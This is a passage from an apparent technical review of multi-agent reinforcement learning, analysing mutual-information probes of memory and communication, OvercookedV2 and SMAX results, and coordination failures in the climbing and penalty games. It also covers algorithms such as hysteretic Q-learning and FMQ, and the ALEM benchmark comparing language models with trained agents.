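H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If an agent's answer always matches the coin, the mutual information between them is 1 bit. If it matches 75 per cent of the time, the mutual information is about 0.19 bits, and if the agent guesses at random, it is zero. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z.

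In the four main probes, A is an agent's action, O its current observation, M its memory or a window of past observations, and τ its observations and actions up to the previous step.

- **Use of history:** I(Mᵢ; Aᵢ | Oᵢ), or what an agent's past adds about its action beyond its current observation.
- **Private information flow:** I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ), or what agent i's information adds about agent j's action beyond everything j itself has observed and done.
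- **Same-step coupling:** I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ), or what one agent's action adds about another's at the same step beyond their current observations.
- **Influence over time:** I(τᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ), averaged over the steps of an episode, or what agent i's past adds about agent j's next action beyond j's own past.

Tessera and colleagues divide each value by the remaining uncertainty about the action to get a score between 0 and 1. A fifth probe measures how well the current observation alone predicts the action.

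Suppose a warehouse robot reaches a junction where left and right look the same, and it turns towards a shelf it passed earlier. If the shelf is equally often on either side, the current observation leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which way the robot will turn. The history removes all of it, so the score for use of history is 1. For a reactive robot, which acts only on its current observation, the true score is always 0. In *Memory Lens*, Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016) used the same idea to study agents playing 49 Atari games. They proved that the information an agent's past adds about its actions sets a lower limit on how much memory any agent needs to behave the same way.

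In the coin game with a flag, private information flow can be zero even though the agents communicate. Suppose the agents have learned a code, and agent 2 sees the flag one step after agent 1 raises it. Influence over time is 1 bit at that step, because agent 2's history before then reveals nothing about the coin. Private information flow is zero because it also conditions on agent 2's current observation, and once the flag is known, the coin adds no information about agent 2's answer.

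The same holds for any team with decentralised execution. Each agent chooses its action from its own history and current observation, plus chance. Once those are known, its teammates' information cannot improve the prediction of its action, unless the agents share a source of random numbers. This probe's exact value should therefore be zero in every scenario, even where one agent badly needs what another knows. The estimate can still be positive if the estimator captures an agent's history imperfectly. Decentralised execution also implies that same-step coupling should be zero whenever both agents are reactive.

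### The shuffled-data baseline

Estimates of mutual information from limited data are often above zero even when the quantities are independent, so Tessera and colleagues also calculated the probes on shuffled data. They shuffled each agent's actions within each episode, which preserves how often the agent takes each action but removes any relation to observations, the past or teammates. They counted a result as positive if the original score exceeded the average score on shuffled data. A scenario passes if any agent gets a positive result under any of the trained algorithms.

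This threshold is low. If the original data had no more structure than the shuffled data, about half of the scores would exceed the average by chance. With four independent tests, one for each combination of algorithm and policy type, at least one would pass about 94 per cent of the time. Dann and colleagues used a stricter rule, in which the original value had to reach the 95th percentile of 100 randomised versions.

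Shuffling also removes the link between an agent's action and its current observation, which most of the probes are supposed to hold fixed. An estimator that accounts for this link imperfectly can therefore give a positive score for use of history where there is none. In a MaBrax task in which the agents control a four-legged body, reactive IPPO agents scored 0.46 on use of history and recurrent ones scored 0.02, even though the true score for reactive agents is zero. The probes could instead shuffle actions only among steps with similar observations, or use reactive agents as the baseline, since any nonzero score they get must be an error.

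### Results across 37 scenarios

The table gives the number of scenarios in which each result was positive.

| Suite | Scenarios | Memory raised return | Private information flow | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
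| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory raised the return in only 16 of 37 scenarios (43 per cent), although the probe for use of history was positive in all 37. Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents often track past information that does not help them. The count of 16 is more reliable than the probe result because it depends mainly on returns. If memory never helped, about two of the 37 tests would still be significant by chance.

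Some of the positive results are very small. In both versions of Overcooked, same-step coupling scored at most 0.02, so one agent's action removed no more than 2 per cent of the remaining uncertainty about the other's. Yet all five original kitchens count as positive. Ten scenarios showed influence over time without same-step coupling. Two of these were SMACv2-style battles, where Tessera and colleagues suggest that agents coordinate by positioning themselves over several steps rather than by acting together at the same moment.

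### Three particle tasks

The MPE tasks are nearly variants of one another because they use the same simulator but give the agents different information. Tessera and colleagues compared them using recurrent MAPPO. The memory gaps are measured in each task's own units of return.

| Task | Who knows what | Memory gap | Use of history | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reference | Each agent knows the other's goal and can send it detailed messages | 6.50 | about 0.06 | low |
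| Speaker-Listener | A stationary speaker knows the goal, and the listener receives only short messages | 14.84 | about 0.10 | above 0.15 |
| Simple Spread | Agents must cover different landmarks without sending messages | 2.50 | highest of the three | about 0.12 |

The high influence in that task is expected, since the listener depends entirely on the speaker to learn the goal. Simple Reference is harder to explain, because memory raised the return significantly even though Tessera and colleagues say that agents there receive the goal information at every step and therefore behave almost reactively. The recurrent network may have just learned better, as in the walking tasks.

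The tasks also differ in the agents' roles and in what earns reward, so we cannot attribute the differences in results to information alone. A controlled version would change only the size of the messages in Speaker-Listener.

### From Overcooked to OvercookedV2

Many researchers had used the game Overcooked to study how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that it did not test what researchers thought it did, and redesigned it in *OvercookedV2*. In the original game's Counter Circuit kitchen, agents averaged 163 points with the partner they had trained with but only 59 with agents from other training runs. The drop looks like a failure to agree on conventions, such as who fetches the plates.

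To test that explanation, Gessler and colleagues trained new agents, again only with their own partners, but started their episodes from situations that mixed pairs had reached. The score with unfamiliar partners rose to 140. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, it rose from 138 to 193, close to the 200 that agents scored with their own partners. Agents from different runs had never trained together and could not have agreed on conventions, so much of the original loss must have come from unfamiliar situations.

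OvercookedV2 makes three main changes:

- Each agent sees only the part of the kitchen within a set distance.
- The game draws a recipe at random and displays it on a block that only nearby agents can see.
- Agents can start in random positions, facing random directions.

Gessler and colleagues added the hidden recipe because limited sight alone does not create meaningful partial observability. In the Demo Cook kitchens, one agent sees the recipe and the other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner uses. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses the simpler of these kitchens to test whether agents can learn from where a partner directs its attention. An agent receives its partner's attention only for the area it can see itself, which keeps the recipe private.

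Varied starting situations narrowed the gap in the new kitchens but did not close it. In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, they raised the score with unfamiliar partners from 36 to 112, while agents that had trained together scored about 170. In a kitchen where one agent can signal the recipe or give up points to reveal it, the score with unfamiliar partners rose only from −55 to −17, while agents that had trained together scored about 155. Unfamiliar situations therefore still explain much of the loss in the first kitchen but little of it in the second.

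Private information flow was positive in 20 per cent of the original kitchens and 82 per cent of those in OvercookedV2. Tessera and colleagues take this as evidence that their probe works, because it matches what the designers intended. But the original game is fully observable, so they tested only IPPO there, which gave each kitchen two chances to pass instead of four. The kitchens also differ, since six of the 11 in OvercookedV2 are new.

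Comparing only reactive IPPO agents avoids the first of these problems. Their average score for private information flow was about 0.04 in the five original kitchens, 0.06 in the same five kitchens in OvercookedV2, and 0.09 in the six new ones. This fits the point that limited sight adds little without a hidden recipe. However, all three scores should be zero in theory, so it is unclear what the probe is measuring.

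The memory results are also puzzling. Gessler and colleagues gave their agents a recurrent network because they thought the agents needed memory, for example to recall the recipe, but Tessera and colleagues found no significant benefit from memory in any of the 11 kitchens. The median memory gap was negative in nine of them. In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, recurrent agents earned about 61 points (the value of three dishes) less than non-recurrent agents.

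One possible explanation is that agents can use what they see in the kitchen in place of memory. An agent that has read the recipe can pick up the right ingredient, then work out what to cook from the ingredient it is holding. The recurrent agents may also have learned poorly, as the negative gaps suggest. The results therefore show that these agents gained nothing from memory, but they do not establish that memory is unnecessary in OvercookedV2.

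### StarCraft-style battles and Hanabi

SMACv2 randomised StarCraft battles so that agents would need their observations, but the probe for private information flow was positive in 67 per cent of the original maps and 67 per cent of the SMACv2-style maps. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign may not have increased agents' reliance on one another's information as intended. This is weak evidence, because the probe was positive in two of only three SMACv2-style maps, and one different result would change the figure to 33 or 100 per cent.

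More surprisingly, memory helped on all nine of the original maps. In the earlier experiments without observations, policies that won on such maps received the timestep as an input. A recurrent network can count steps, so the agents may be using memory partly to track time. If so, a positive memory gap does not show that they need to remember anything about the enemy. Giving the reactive agents the timestep would test this.

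In two-player Hanabi, memory raised the median score by 0.279 points, which was not significant, and neither private information flow nor same-step coupling was positive. Players still depend on hints about their own cards, so these results do not show that the game is easy or that players can do without each other's information.

A more likely explanation is that the agents learned poorly. Tessera and colleagues say that their agents did not use recurrent networks well in this game. MAPPO also scored a median of 1.313 points below IPPO, whereas the two were almost equal in Yu and colleagues' two-player experiments. Yu and colleagues also found that MAPPO matched or beat two strong Q-learning methods in nearly every version of the game they tested, so PPO methods can learn to play it well. The possible benefit of memory also depends on whether the current observation already lists past hints.

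### When agents learn about their partners

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for information about teammates in agents' memory. They trained a recurrent agent in Overcooked with partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agent could not see these speeds directly, but it had an extra action that assigned its partner to one of the two jobs. Two comparison agents had the same type of network, but one trained with a single partner, and the other trained with varied partners but could not assign them jobs.

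The researchers then trained linear classifiers to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The classifiers did no better than chance at the start of an episode and improved as the agent spent time with its partner. They were most accurate for the agent that could assign jobs to varied partners and least accurate for the one that could not assign jobs. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents come to model their partners when they can influence what those partners do.

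The classifiers show that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. Even the agent trained with one partner, which never needed to tell partners apart, carried some information about their speeds. A slow partner leaves visible signs in the kitchen, and a recurrent network may record them even if it doesn't need them. The ability to assign jobs may also let an agent see its partner attempt both jobs.

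The main agent's behavior toward its partners is stronger evidence. It tended to assign each partner the job that partner did faster, even when it had not met the partner in training. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. The agent moved the new partner to the other job, and soup production recovered.

They also trained "blind" agents that sensed only their own position, orientation, current square and what they were holding. A blind agent with memory, trained with varied partners, delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. The low score without memory is weak evidence about partner modelling, because a blind agent without memory cannot keep track of the kitchen either.

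In the original Overcooked, memory did not help in any of the five kitchens that Tessera and colleagues tested, where both agents trained together. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that recurrent agents did better overall than reactive ones when their partners varied. Whether an agent benefits from memory in a fully visible kitchen may therefore depend on its partners.

### Dependence, causes and what a task requires

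Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure statistical dependence, not causation. Suppose one robot sees a randomly placed light, a second robot sees it one step later, and each moves towards it. The first robot's past predicts the second robot's action, so the measured influence over time is positive, even though neither robot affects the other.

Establishing a cause requires an intervention. In the coin game, replacing the flag with a random one would lower a well-trained team's return from 1 to 0.5, which would show that agent 2 relies on the flag. Tessera and colleagues ran a related test by adding noise to the observations of reactive IPPO agents in two MPE tasks. Returns fell more in Simple Spread than in Simple Reference, as the observation probe had suggested. This confirms that agents in Simple Spread depend more on what they observe, but it does not separate information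 about teammates from information about landmarks.

Even an intervention tests only what the trained agents use, which may differ from what the task requires. If two agents never learn a code for the flag, every probe of communication will give a result close to zero, even though the agents need a code to get the best return. Agents may also learn to rely on memory in a task that a reactive policy could solve equally well. Erasing their memory after training would then lower the return, because they never learned to act without it.

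As with the open-loop policies in StarCraft, a single reactive policy that reaches the best possible return proves that a task does not require memory. Failing to find such a policy does not prove that the task requires memory. That proof needs an upper limit, below the best possible return, on what any reactive policy can achieve. At the warehouse junction, for example, a reactive robot can choose correctly only half the time.

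## Coordination when mismatched actions are costly

A team can also fail in a fully observed Markov game with a shared reward, where neither hidden information nor conflicting interests can explain a poor result. The remaining difficulty is coordination, because the reward depends on the joint action but each agent chooses its part without knowing what the others are choosing at the same moment.

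A central controller would avoid this problem by choosing the best joint action directly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses Nash equilibria to describe what separate agents lose by comparison. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part. With a shared reward, every best joint policy is an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can be far from the best. Suppose two agents earn 100 if both choose action 1, 0 if both choose action 0, and −10 if they choose differently. Once both choose 0, either agent would lose 10 by switching alone, so the pair can stay there indefinitely.

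### Plans that do not mix and plans that punish a mismatch

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, distinguish two causes of such failures. One is that a game may have several equally good equilibria that are what they call incompatible, meaning that the return falls when one agent follows its part of one equilibrium and the rest follow another. In the matching game, one training run may settle on L and another on R. As Garrido-Merchán notes of an equivalent game, an agent from one run then earns 0 when paired with an agent from the other, even though each run succeeded on its own.

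The other cause is a shadowed equilibrium, a good joint choice that learners avoid because they do badly on average when a partner deviates from it. Many authors call this relative overgeneralisation. A learner that cannot predict its partner judges each action by its average result, so a single large penalty can make an action in the best joint choice look worse than a mediocre but safe one.

### The climbing game

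Claus and Boutilier introduced the climbing game in 1998. Two agents choose actions at the same time, and both receive the payoff for that pair of actions. The game has only one best plan, so incompatible plans cannot be the cause of any failure.

| | Agent 2 picks a | Agent 2 picks b | Agent 2 picks c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 picks c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

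Early in training the partner behaves almost at random. If agent 2 picks each action a third of the time, agent 1's actions are worth

- a: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33
- b: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67
- c: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67

Action c also has the highest average payoff for agent 2, so both agents start there and get 5. Agent 1 then learns that playing b while agent 2 plays c raises the payoff to 6. Once agent 1 plays b, agent 2 can raise the payoff to 7 by playing b as well. They then stay at b, because an agent that switches to a alone gets −30, and the pair gets 11 only if both switch together.

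The difficulty is finding the best plan, not keeping it. If the partner has settled on a and explores at random with probability ε, a remains the best reply for either agent while ε is below about 0.52. If the partner has settled on b, a is not the best reply at any exploration rate. In the Stag Hunt that Ganguly and colleagues analysed, the worry is instead that cooperation may collapse after agents find it. They argue that learning methods which discount bad results help agents discover cooperation but give no principled way to retain it.

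An agent with a perfect table of joint values still picks c if it averages over its partner's possible actions, because the averages are again −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, compared two ways of using such a table in a predator-prey task: each predator averaged over its partner's actions, or both predators took the best joint action. On a 5 × 5 grid with fast prey and unlimited stamina, taking the best joint action cut the time to capture by 42 per cent. It did not help on an 8 × 8 grid, where the predators had mostly never tried the best joint action.

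### The penalty game as a dial

The penalty game, with its adjustable penalty k, combines both causes. In the version that Matignon and colleagues use, the agents earn 10 if both play a or both play c, k if one plays a and the other c, 2 if both play b, and 0 otherwise. The two best plans are therefore incompatible for any k below 10. At k = 0, agents that mismatch miss the reward of 10 but receive no further penalty. Lowering k below 0 adds a penalty without changing the number of best plans.

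Against a uniformly random partner, the expected payoff is (10 + k)/3 for action a and 2/3 for the safe action b, so a is better only when k is above −8. The expected payoff of a is 3.33 at k = 0 and −5 at k = −25. The results from Papoudakis and colleagues fit this prediction. All nine deep-learning algorithms they tested found a best plan at k = 0 and settled on the safe action at k = −25. Tests at values such as −4 and −12 would show whether the change happens near −8.

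The threshold also shifts as the partner learns. If the partner has cut its use of b to 10 per cent and splits the rest equally between a and c, action a is better whenever k is above about −9.6.

Matignon and colleagues formally define shadowing by worst cases rather than averages. A joint action shadows an equilibrium if the worst payoff after one agent deviates from the equilibrium is lower than the worst payoff after one agent deviates from that joint action. By this test, the safe plan shadows both best plans whenever k is negative, but when k is between −8 and 0, a learner's early averages still favour a best plan. The definition identifies games that could cause trouble, while the averages are a better guide to whether an ordinary learner will have trouble at the start.

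Experiments that use this game to study incompatible plans also need to account for how agents break ties. If two untrained agents value all actions equally and both take the first one listed, they immediately earn 10 in this version. They would earn k in the version that Papoudakis and colleagues used, which lists one agent's actions in reverse order. Atif and Atif point out that a shared tie-breaking rule works as a convention between agents. In their experiments on the larger grid, a default tie-breaking rule determined which learning method won, even though the agents had passed a check that they had learned something. Breaking ties at random avoids this problem.

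### Adding noise to the climbing game

Two noisy versions of the climbing game, which Kapetanakis and Kudenko proposed in 2002, also make it difficult to tell a partner's behaviour apart from chance. In the partly stochastic version, the joint action (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of always 7. The average rewards and the best plan are unchanged, so any additional loss comes from the learning gap.

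This noise defeats a learner that records only the best result of each action. In the original game, such a learner ignores the −30 and correctly chooses a, whose best result is 11. In the noisy version, the best result for b is 14, so the learner chooses b, although (b, b) is worth only 7 on average. If the noisy payoffs were 10 and 4 instead, the learner would still choose a, because 10 is less than 11.

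In the fully stochastic version, every joint action has two possible payoffs. For example, (a, a) gives 10 or 12, and a mismatch between a and b gives 5 or −65. As Matignon and colleagues print it, this version is not quite a pure test of noise, because it also raises one average payoff from 0 to 6, where agent 1 picks c and agent 2 picks b.

### Five challenges and five algorithms

Matignon and colleagues name five challenges for independent learners. Two are the incompatible best plans, which they call Pareto-selection, and shadowed equilibria. The others are non-stationarity, noise in the game itself, and the noise from partners' exploration. They then compared five relatives of Q-learning:

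- **Decentralised Q-learning** is IQL with a table of values instead of a neural network.
- **Distributed Q-learning** raises an estimate after a better result but never lowers it. It also changes its policy only when another action looks strictly better, which helps the agents stay with one of several best plans.
- **Hysteretic Q-learning** lowers its estimates more slowly than it raises them, for example with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1.
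- **WoLF-PHC** (win or learn fast, policy hill climbing) shifts its action probabilities gradually towards the action with the highest value, and does so faster when it is doing worse than its own average policy.
- **Recursive FMQ** (frequency maximum Q-value) keeps the average and the maximum reward of each action and blends them according to how often the maximum occurs.

Recursive FMQ scores an action as (1 − F) × average + F × maximum, where F is the estimated frequency of the maximum. In the partly stochastic climbing game, action b scores 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 14 = 10.5 when the partner always plays b. Action a scores 11 when the partner always plays a, so the algorithm can still rank the best plan first.

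The table gives the percentage of 500 trials in which the agents' preferred actions at the end formed a best joint action. A dash means Matignon and colleagues did not run the test.

| Game | Main difficulties | Decentralised | Distributed | Hysteretic | WoLF-PHC | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, k = 0 | Incompatible plans | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty, k = −100 | Incompatible plans, shadowing | 97 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
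| Climbing | Shadowing | 16 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Climbing, partly stochastic | Shadowing, noise | – | 7 | 82 | – | 100 |
| Climbing, fully stochastic | Shadowing, noise | – | – | 0 | – | 58 |

Incompatible plans alone caused no failures. If one agent slightly favours action *a*, then *a* becomes the better choice for its partner too, and the preference grows. This happens only when agents train together, so the result does not rule out failures between agents from separate runs.

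In the climbing game, shadowing caused WoLF-PHC to fail completely and decentralised Q-learning to fail most of the time. Distributed Q-learning solved every noise-free game, as theory guarantees, but failed once noise made a bad plan look good. Recursive FMQ did best overall, but it applies only to single-step games.

The 97 per cent for decentralised Q-learning at k = −100 seems to contradict the averages above, which strongly favour the safe action. The learning rate of 0.9 that Matignon and colleagues used there probably explains this in part. At that rate, each estimate mostly reflects the last reward for an action, so the agent hardly averages. They also tuned how quickly the agents reduced exploration. The agents chose actions with probabilities that depended on a temperature, which started at 5,000 and shrank by a constant factor after each round.

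| Factor per round | Trials that reached a best plan |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | 73.4% |

The game, the penalty and the algorithm are the same in every row. A success rate on the penalty game is therefore weak evidence of how difficult the game is unless the researcher also reports the exploration schedule and how much they tuned it.

Matignon and colleagues used all their experiments to list which challenges each algorithm overcomes. In their assessment, decentralised and hysteretic Q-learning handle incompatible plans only if exploration falls at a suitable rate, and both cope poorly with partners' exploration. They rate WoLF-PHC and recursive FMQ as good at coping with partners' exploration, and distributed Q-learning as fully robust to it. The list omits non-stationarity. All the agents learn in every game, so no comparison isolates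 non-stationarity from the other four challenges.

A new version of a game can easily lose the original's difficulty, as the penalty game for more than two agents shows. When every agent plays either a or c, the team earns 10 if at least half play a and −100 otherwise. With two agents, a is worth 6.67 against a random partner and the alternative b only 1.33, so aiming for the best outcome is no longer risky. WoLF-PHC reached that outcome in 100 per cent of trials without noise, compared with 0 per cent in the ordinary penalty game at k = −100.

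### A worked example from 2026

Garrido-Merchán uses another version of the penalty game to argue that independent learners can end up with the worst equilibrium.

| | Agent 2 picks 0 | Agent 2 picks 1 | Agent 2 picks 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks 0 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks 1 | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Against a random partner, actions 0, 1 and 2 have expected rewards of −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33, so both agents start with action 2. In the climbing game, the agents could improve on their safe starting point one at a time, but here (2, 2) is an equilibrium, and an agent that switches actions alone gets 0 instead of 4. Garrido-Merchán concludes that independent Q-learners get 4 instead of 10.

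The calculation explains why learners would start in the wrong place, but it is not a training result. Decentralised Q-learning succeeds at k = −100, which shows that agents can recover from a bad start with the right learning rate and exploration schedule. The claim is more convincing for learners that average over many rounds.

Garrido-Merchán also claims more broadly that independent learners with persistent exploration select the equilibrium most robust to a partner's mistakes, even if its reward is lower. The evidence is a calculation for a Stag Hunt in which agents revise their choices one at a time and usually pick the better reply to the partner's current choice. As the agents make fewer random choices, they spend nearly all their time hunting hare, for a reward of 3 each, rather than stag, for a reward of 4 each.

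That example does not carry over to a shared reward, because the two agents' interests differ when one hunts stag alone and gets 1 while its partner gets 3. Under the same learning rule with a shared reward, the long-run probability of each joint action is proportional to exp(β × payoff), where a higher β means fewer random choices. With β = 1 in the table above, the agents would spend about 98 per cent of their time on the joint action worth 10, although they might take a long time to find it. The trap therefore depends on both the payoffs and how agents learn, particularly whether they average over a partner's random behaviour.

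### How far deep learning confirms the pattern

The penalty game provides the clearest confirmation from deep learning, because only k changed and all nine algorithms failed in the same way. The climbing game is also still used as a test. *QSIM* (2026), which proposes a fix for overestimated values in multi-agent Q-learning, notes that many algorithms still miss the payoff of 11 or settle for safer outcomes.

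Training the agents' values together does not necessarily help. VDN, which adds up one value per agent, can reproduce the averaging problem exactly. If it trains on uniformly random joint actions in the climbing game, the sum that best fits the payoffs ranks each agent's actions by their average payoffs, so both agents choose c.

QMIX can represent more than sums of the agents' individual values, but Garrido-Merchán gives a small game that it cannot represent. Two agents earn 8 if both choose action 0, 0 if both choose action 1, and −12 if they differ. Action 0 is therefore better by 20 when the partner chooses 0 and worse by 12 when the partner chooses 1, whereas QMIX requires the same action to rank higher in both cases. QMIX could still choose the right joint action here, so inaccurate values do not always lead to poor coordination.

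Lyu and Amato (2020) adapted the idea behind hysteretic learning to neural networks in *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent learns a distribution of possible returns instead of a single average. When a result is worse than expected, the agent lowers its estimates by less if the result was unlikely under that distribution, because a partner's exploration may have caused it. In training with four agents, the likelihood measure was lower when teammates were exploring than when the agent itself was.

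They compared this method with lenient learning, which often ignores bad results at first but ignores them less as the agent gains experience. The agents had to reach a moving target on a 4 × 4 grid at the same time. With four agents, lenient learning failed in half the attempts, while the new method's failure rate fell to zero. With five agents, only the new method learned an effective policy, and its results were noisy.

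Lyu and Amato describe shadowed equilibria as the main problem they address, but this task does not isolate that problem. An agent that reaches the target alone earns 0, the same as for any other failure, so no penalty makes the best plan look bad. Success requires several agents to arrive together, which rarely happens by chance, and that alone may explain why lenient learning failed. The results are evidence that discounting bad outcomes helps, but weaker evidence about why ordinary learners fail.

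### A coordination dial in a long task

ALEM, a survival game in which agents explore, craft tools and fight, has a setting that adjusts coordination without changing the number of opportunities to coordinate. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) built it to compare language models with trained agents in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*. In each episode, the game randomly selects some tasks, such as mining a block, that agents must perform together. Some require agents to act simultaneously, and others require one agent to finish, within a time limit, what another started.

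The dial α changes four rules but keeps the same map and the same frequency of coordination tasks.

| Rule | Easy (α = 0.3) | Medium (α = 0.6) | Hard (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting for how often a task needs every agent | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Limits on the time for a handover | 9 to 17 steps | 5 to 10 steps | 3 to 6 steps |
| Failure rate of solo attempts at tasks that allow them | 30% | 60% | 90% |
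| Success rate of an agent doing another specialist's job | 70% | 40% | 10% |

Tessera and colleagues report rewards from coordination tasks separately from other rewards, each as a percentage of the maximum for its category. They give results for the best of four MARL algorithms at each difficulty, and for a scripted team with access to the full state and each task's requirements.

| Agents | Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
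|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARL, 100 million steps | Coordination | 20.0 | 17.0 | 5.6 |
| | Other | 11.6 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| MARL, 1 billion steps | Coordination | 22.0 | 19.8 | 17.6 |
| | Other | 21.0 | 20.1 | 13.6 |
| Scripted team | Coordination | 36.5 | 31.8 | 17.0 |
| | Other | 27.1 | 25.7 | 7.3 |
| Average of 13 language models | Coordination | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| | Other | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

The dial affects more than coordination, but this is not apparent after 100 million training steps. At that point, the coordination reward falls by 14.4 points and the other reward stays near 12. After a billion steps, the coordination reward falls by only 4.4 points and the other reward falls by 7.4. Agents with more training reach parts of the game where the rules about specialists probably matter for ordinary tasks too. The scripted team's other reward also falls sharply.

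Since four rules change together, the scores do not show which of them causes the loss. The percentages use a fixed maximum, so they also do not show how much the best possible return falls. A controlled version would change only one rule, such as the time limit for handovers.

Most of the language models coordinated too little for a change in difficulty to show, so their flat average does not mean that coordination is equally easy for them at all three settings. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 17.5 on coordination at the hard setting, about the same as the agents trained for a billion steps. When it could not send messages, its coordination score fell to 5.3, while the rest of its reward fell only from 13.8 to 11.6. GPT-5.4 scored 11.8 on other tasks at the hard setting but only 4.2 on coordination.

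Teams of different models scored an average of 3.3 points lower on coordination than teams of identical copies of the same models. Tessera and colleagues suggest that mixed teams may have trouble aligning their conventions. Identical copies may share default choices, as agents with a shared tie rule do, but the experiment does not test this directly.

ALEM's α controls something different from the penalty k. A failed joint attempt in ALEM mostly wastes time and materials rather than incurring a large penalty, and a failed handover in construction returns the materials. Some tasks offer a safe solo reward alongside a larger joint one, as in a Stag Hunt, but raising α makes the safe option less attractive because solo attempts fail more often. ALEM's agents also have limited views and individual rewards by default, so a low score could have causes that the matrix games rule out.

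### From one-step games to long tasks

Some failures in the matrix games also occur in longer tasks. Matignon and colleagues tested a game by Boutilier in which agent 1 first chooses between a safe route and a risky one. On the risky route, both agents must then pick the same action or receive k. In the noisy version, the reward for the safe route is 14 or 0 instead of 7. The table shows the percentage of 200 trials that ended in the best outcome.

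| Algorithm | k = 0 | k = −100 | k = 0, noisy | k = −100, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised Q-learning | 100 | 6 | 100 | 12 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 39 |
| WoLF-PHC | 100 | 8 | 100 | 14 |

WoLF-PHC again failed because of the penalty, and distributed Q-learning because of the noise. Hysteretic Q-learning worked with the penalty or the noise alone, but not with both. Decentralised Q-learning did much worse than in the penalty game with k = −100, perhaps because it now used a learning rate of 0.1 and a constant exploration rate.

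The prediction for WoLF-PHC was wrong when two predators had to catch a prey on a 10 × 10 grid. A capture earned a reward of 10, while a collision or an attack without the partner's support brought a penalty of 50. WoLF-PHC and hysteretic Q-learning did best, with about 40 captures per trial of 1,000 steps, even though WoLF-PHC had failed completely on the climbing game. This is probably because the predators saw each other's positions. A predator could wait until its partner was in place before attacking, whereas an agent in a matrix game gets no sign of what its partner is about to do.

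Distributed Q-learning's weakness carried over more consistently. In the same task, where actions sometimes had random effects, it made about 25 captures per trial but incurred about six penalties. Each capture earned 10 points and each penalty subtracted 50, so it had a net loss of roughly 55 points per trial. When four predators with coarse vision had to surround a prey, it never learned to coordinate.

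In longer tasks, averages can also hide large differences between runs. WoLF-PHC had the best average with four predators, but three of its five runs reached about 100 captures and the other two made none. Nobody knows the best return in the predator tasks, so Matignon and colleagues could only compare the algorithms with one another, whereas in a matrix game an experimenter can check whether the agents found the best plan.

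Many long tasks that require joint action have no heavy penalty for mismatched actions. Lin and colleagues tested their method on the climbing and penalty games and on a version of Level-Based Foraging in which both agents must load every item at the same moment. In the foraging task, for example, an agent that tries to load alone mainly loses time. A short delay is much less likely than the climbing game's payoff of −30 to make the best plan look bad on average, so failure in the climbing game gives little reason to expect failure in the foraging task.

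The predator task would allow a more direct test. Matignon and colleagues used a single penalty of 50, but an experimenter could train the same algorithms with penalties of 0, 10, 50 and 200, then repeat the runs with each predator's partner hidden until the attack. If the matrix games predict failure mainly where agents cannot see a partner's intentions, larger penalties should reduce WoLF-PHC's performance far more when the partner is hidden.

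## Action-space size and the number of agents

Many learners fail at the climbing game even though it has only nine joint actions, so a team task can be hard without being large. Size is a separate difficulty, and it can mean either the number of actions each agent has or the number of joint actions.

### Which learners pay for which kind of growth

Matignon and colleagues give the example of seven agents with six actions each. Independent Q-learners need 7 × 6 = 42 values per state in total, because each agent stores values only for its own actions. A joint learner stores a value for every joint action, so it needs 6⁷ = 279,936 per state. Adding an agent, or one more action per agent, multiplies the joint learner's total but only slightly increases the independent learners' total.

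| Team | Values per state, independent learners | Values per state, joint learner |
|---|---|---|
| 7 agents, 6 actions each | 42 | 279,936 |
| 7 agents, 7 actions each | 49 | 823,543 |
| 8 agents, 6 actions each | 48 | 1,679,616 |

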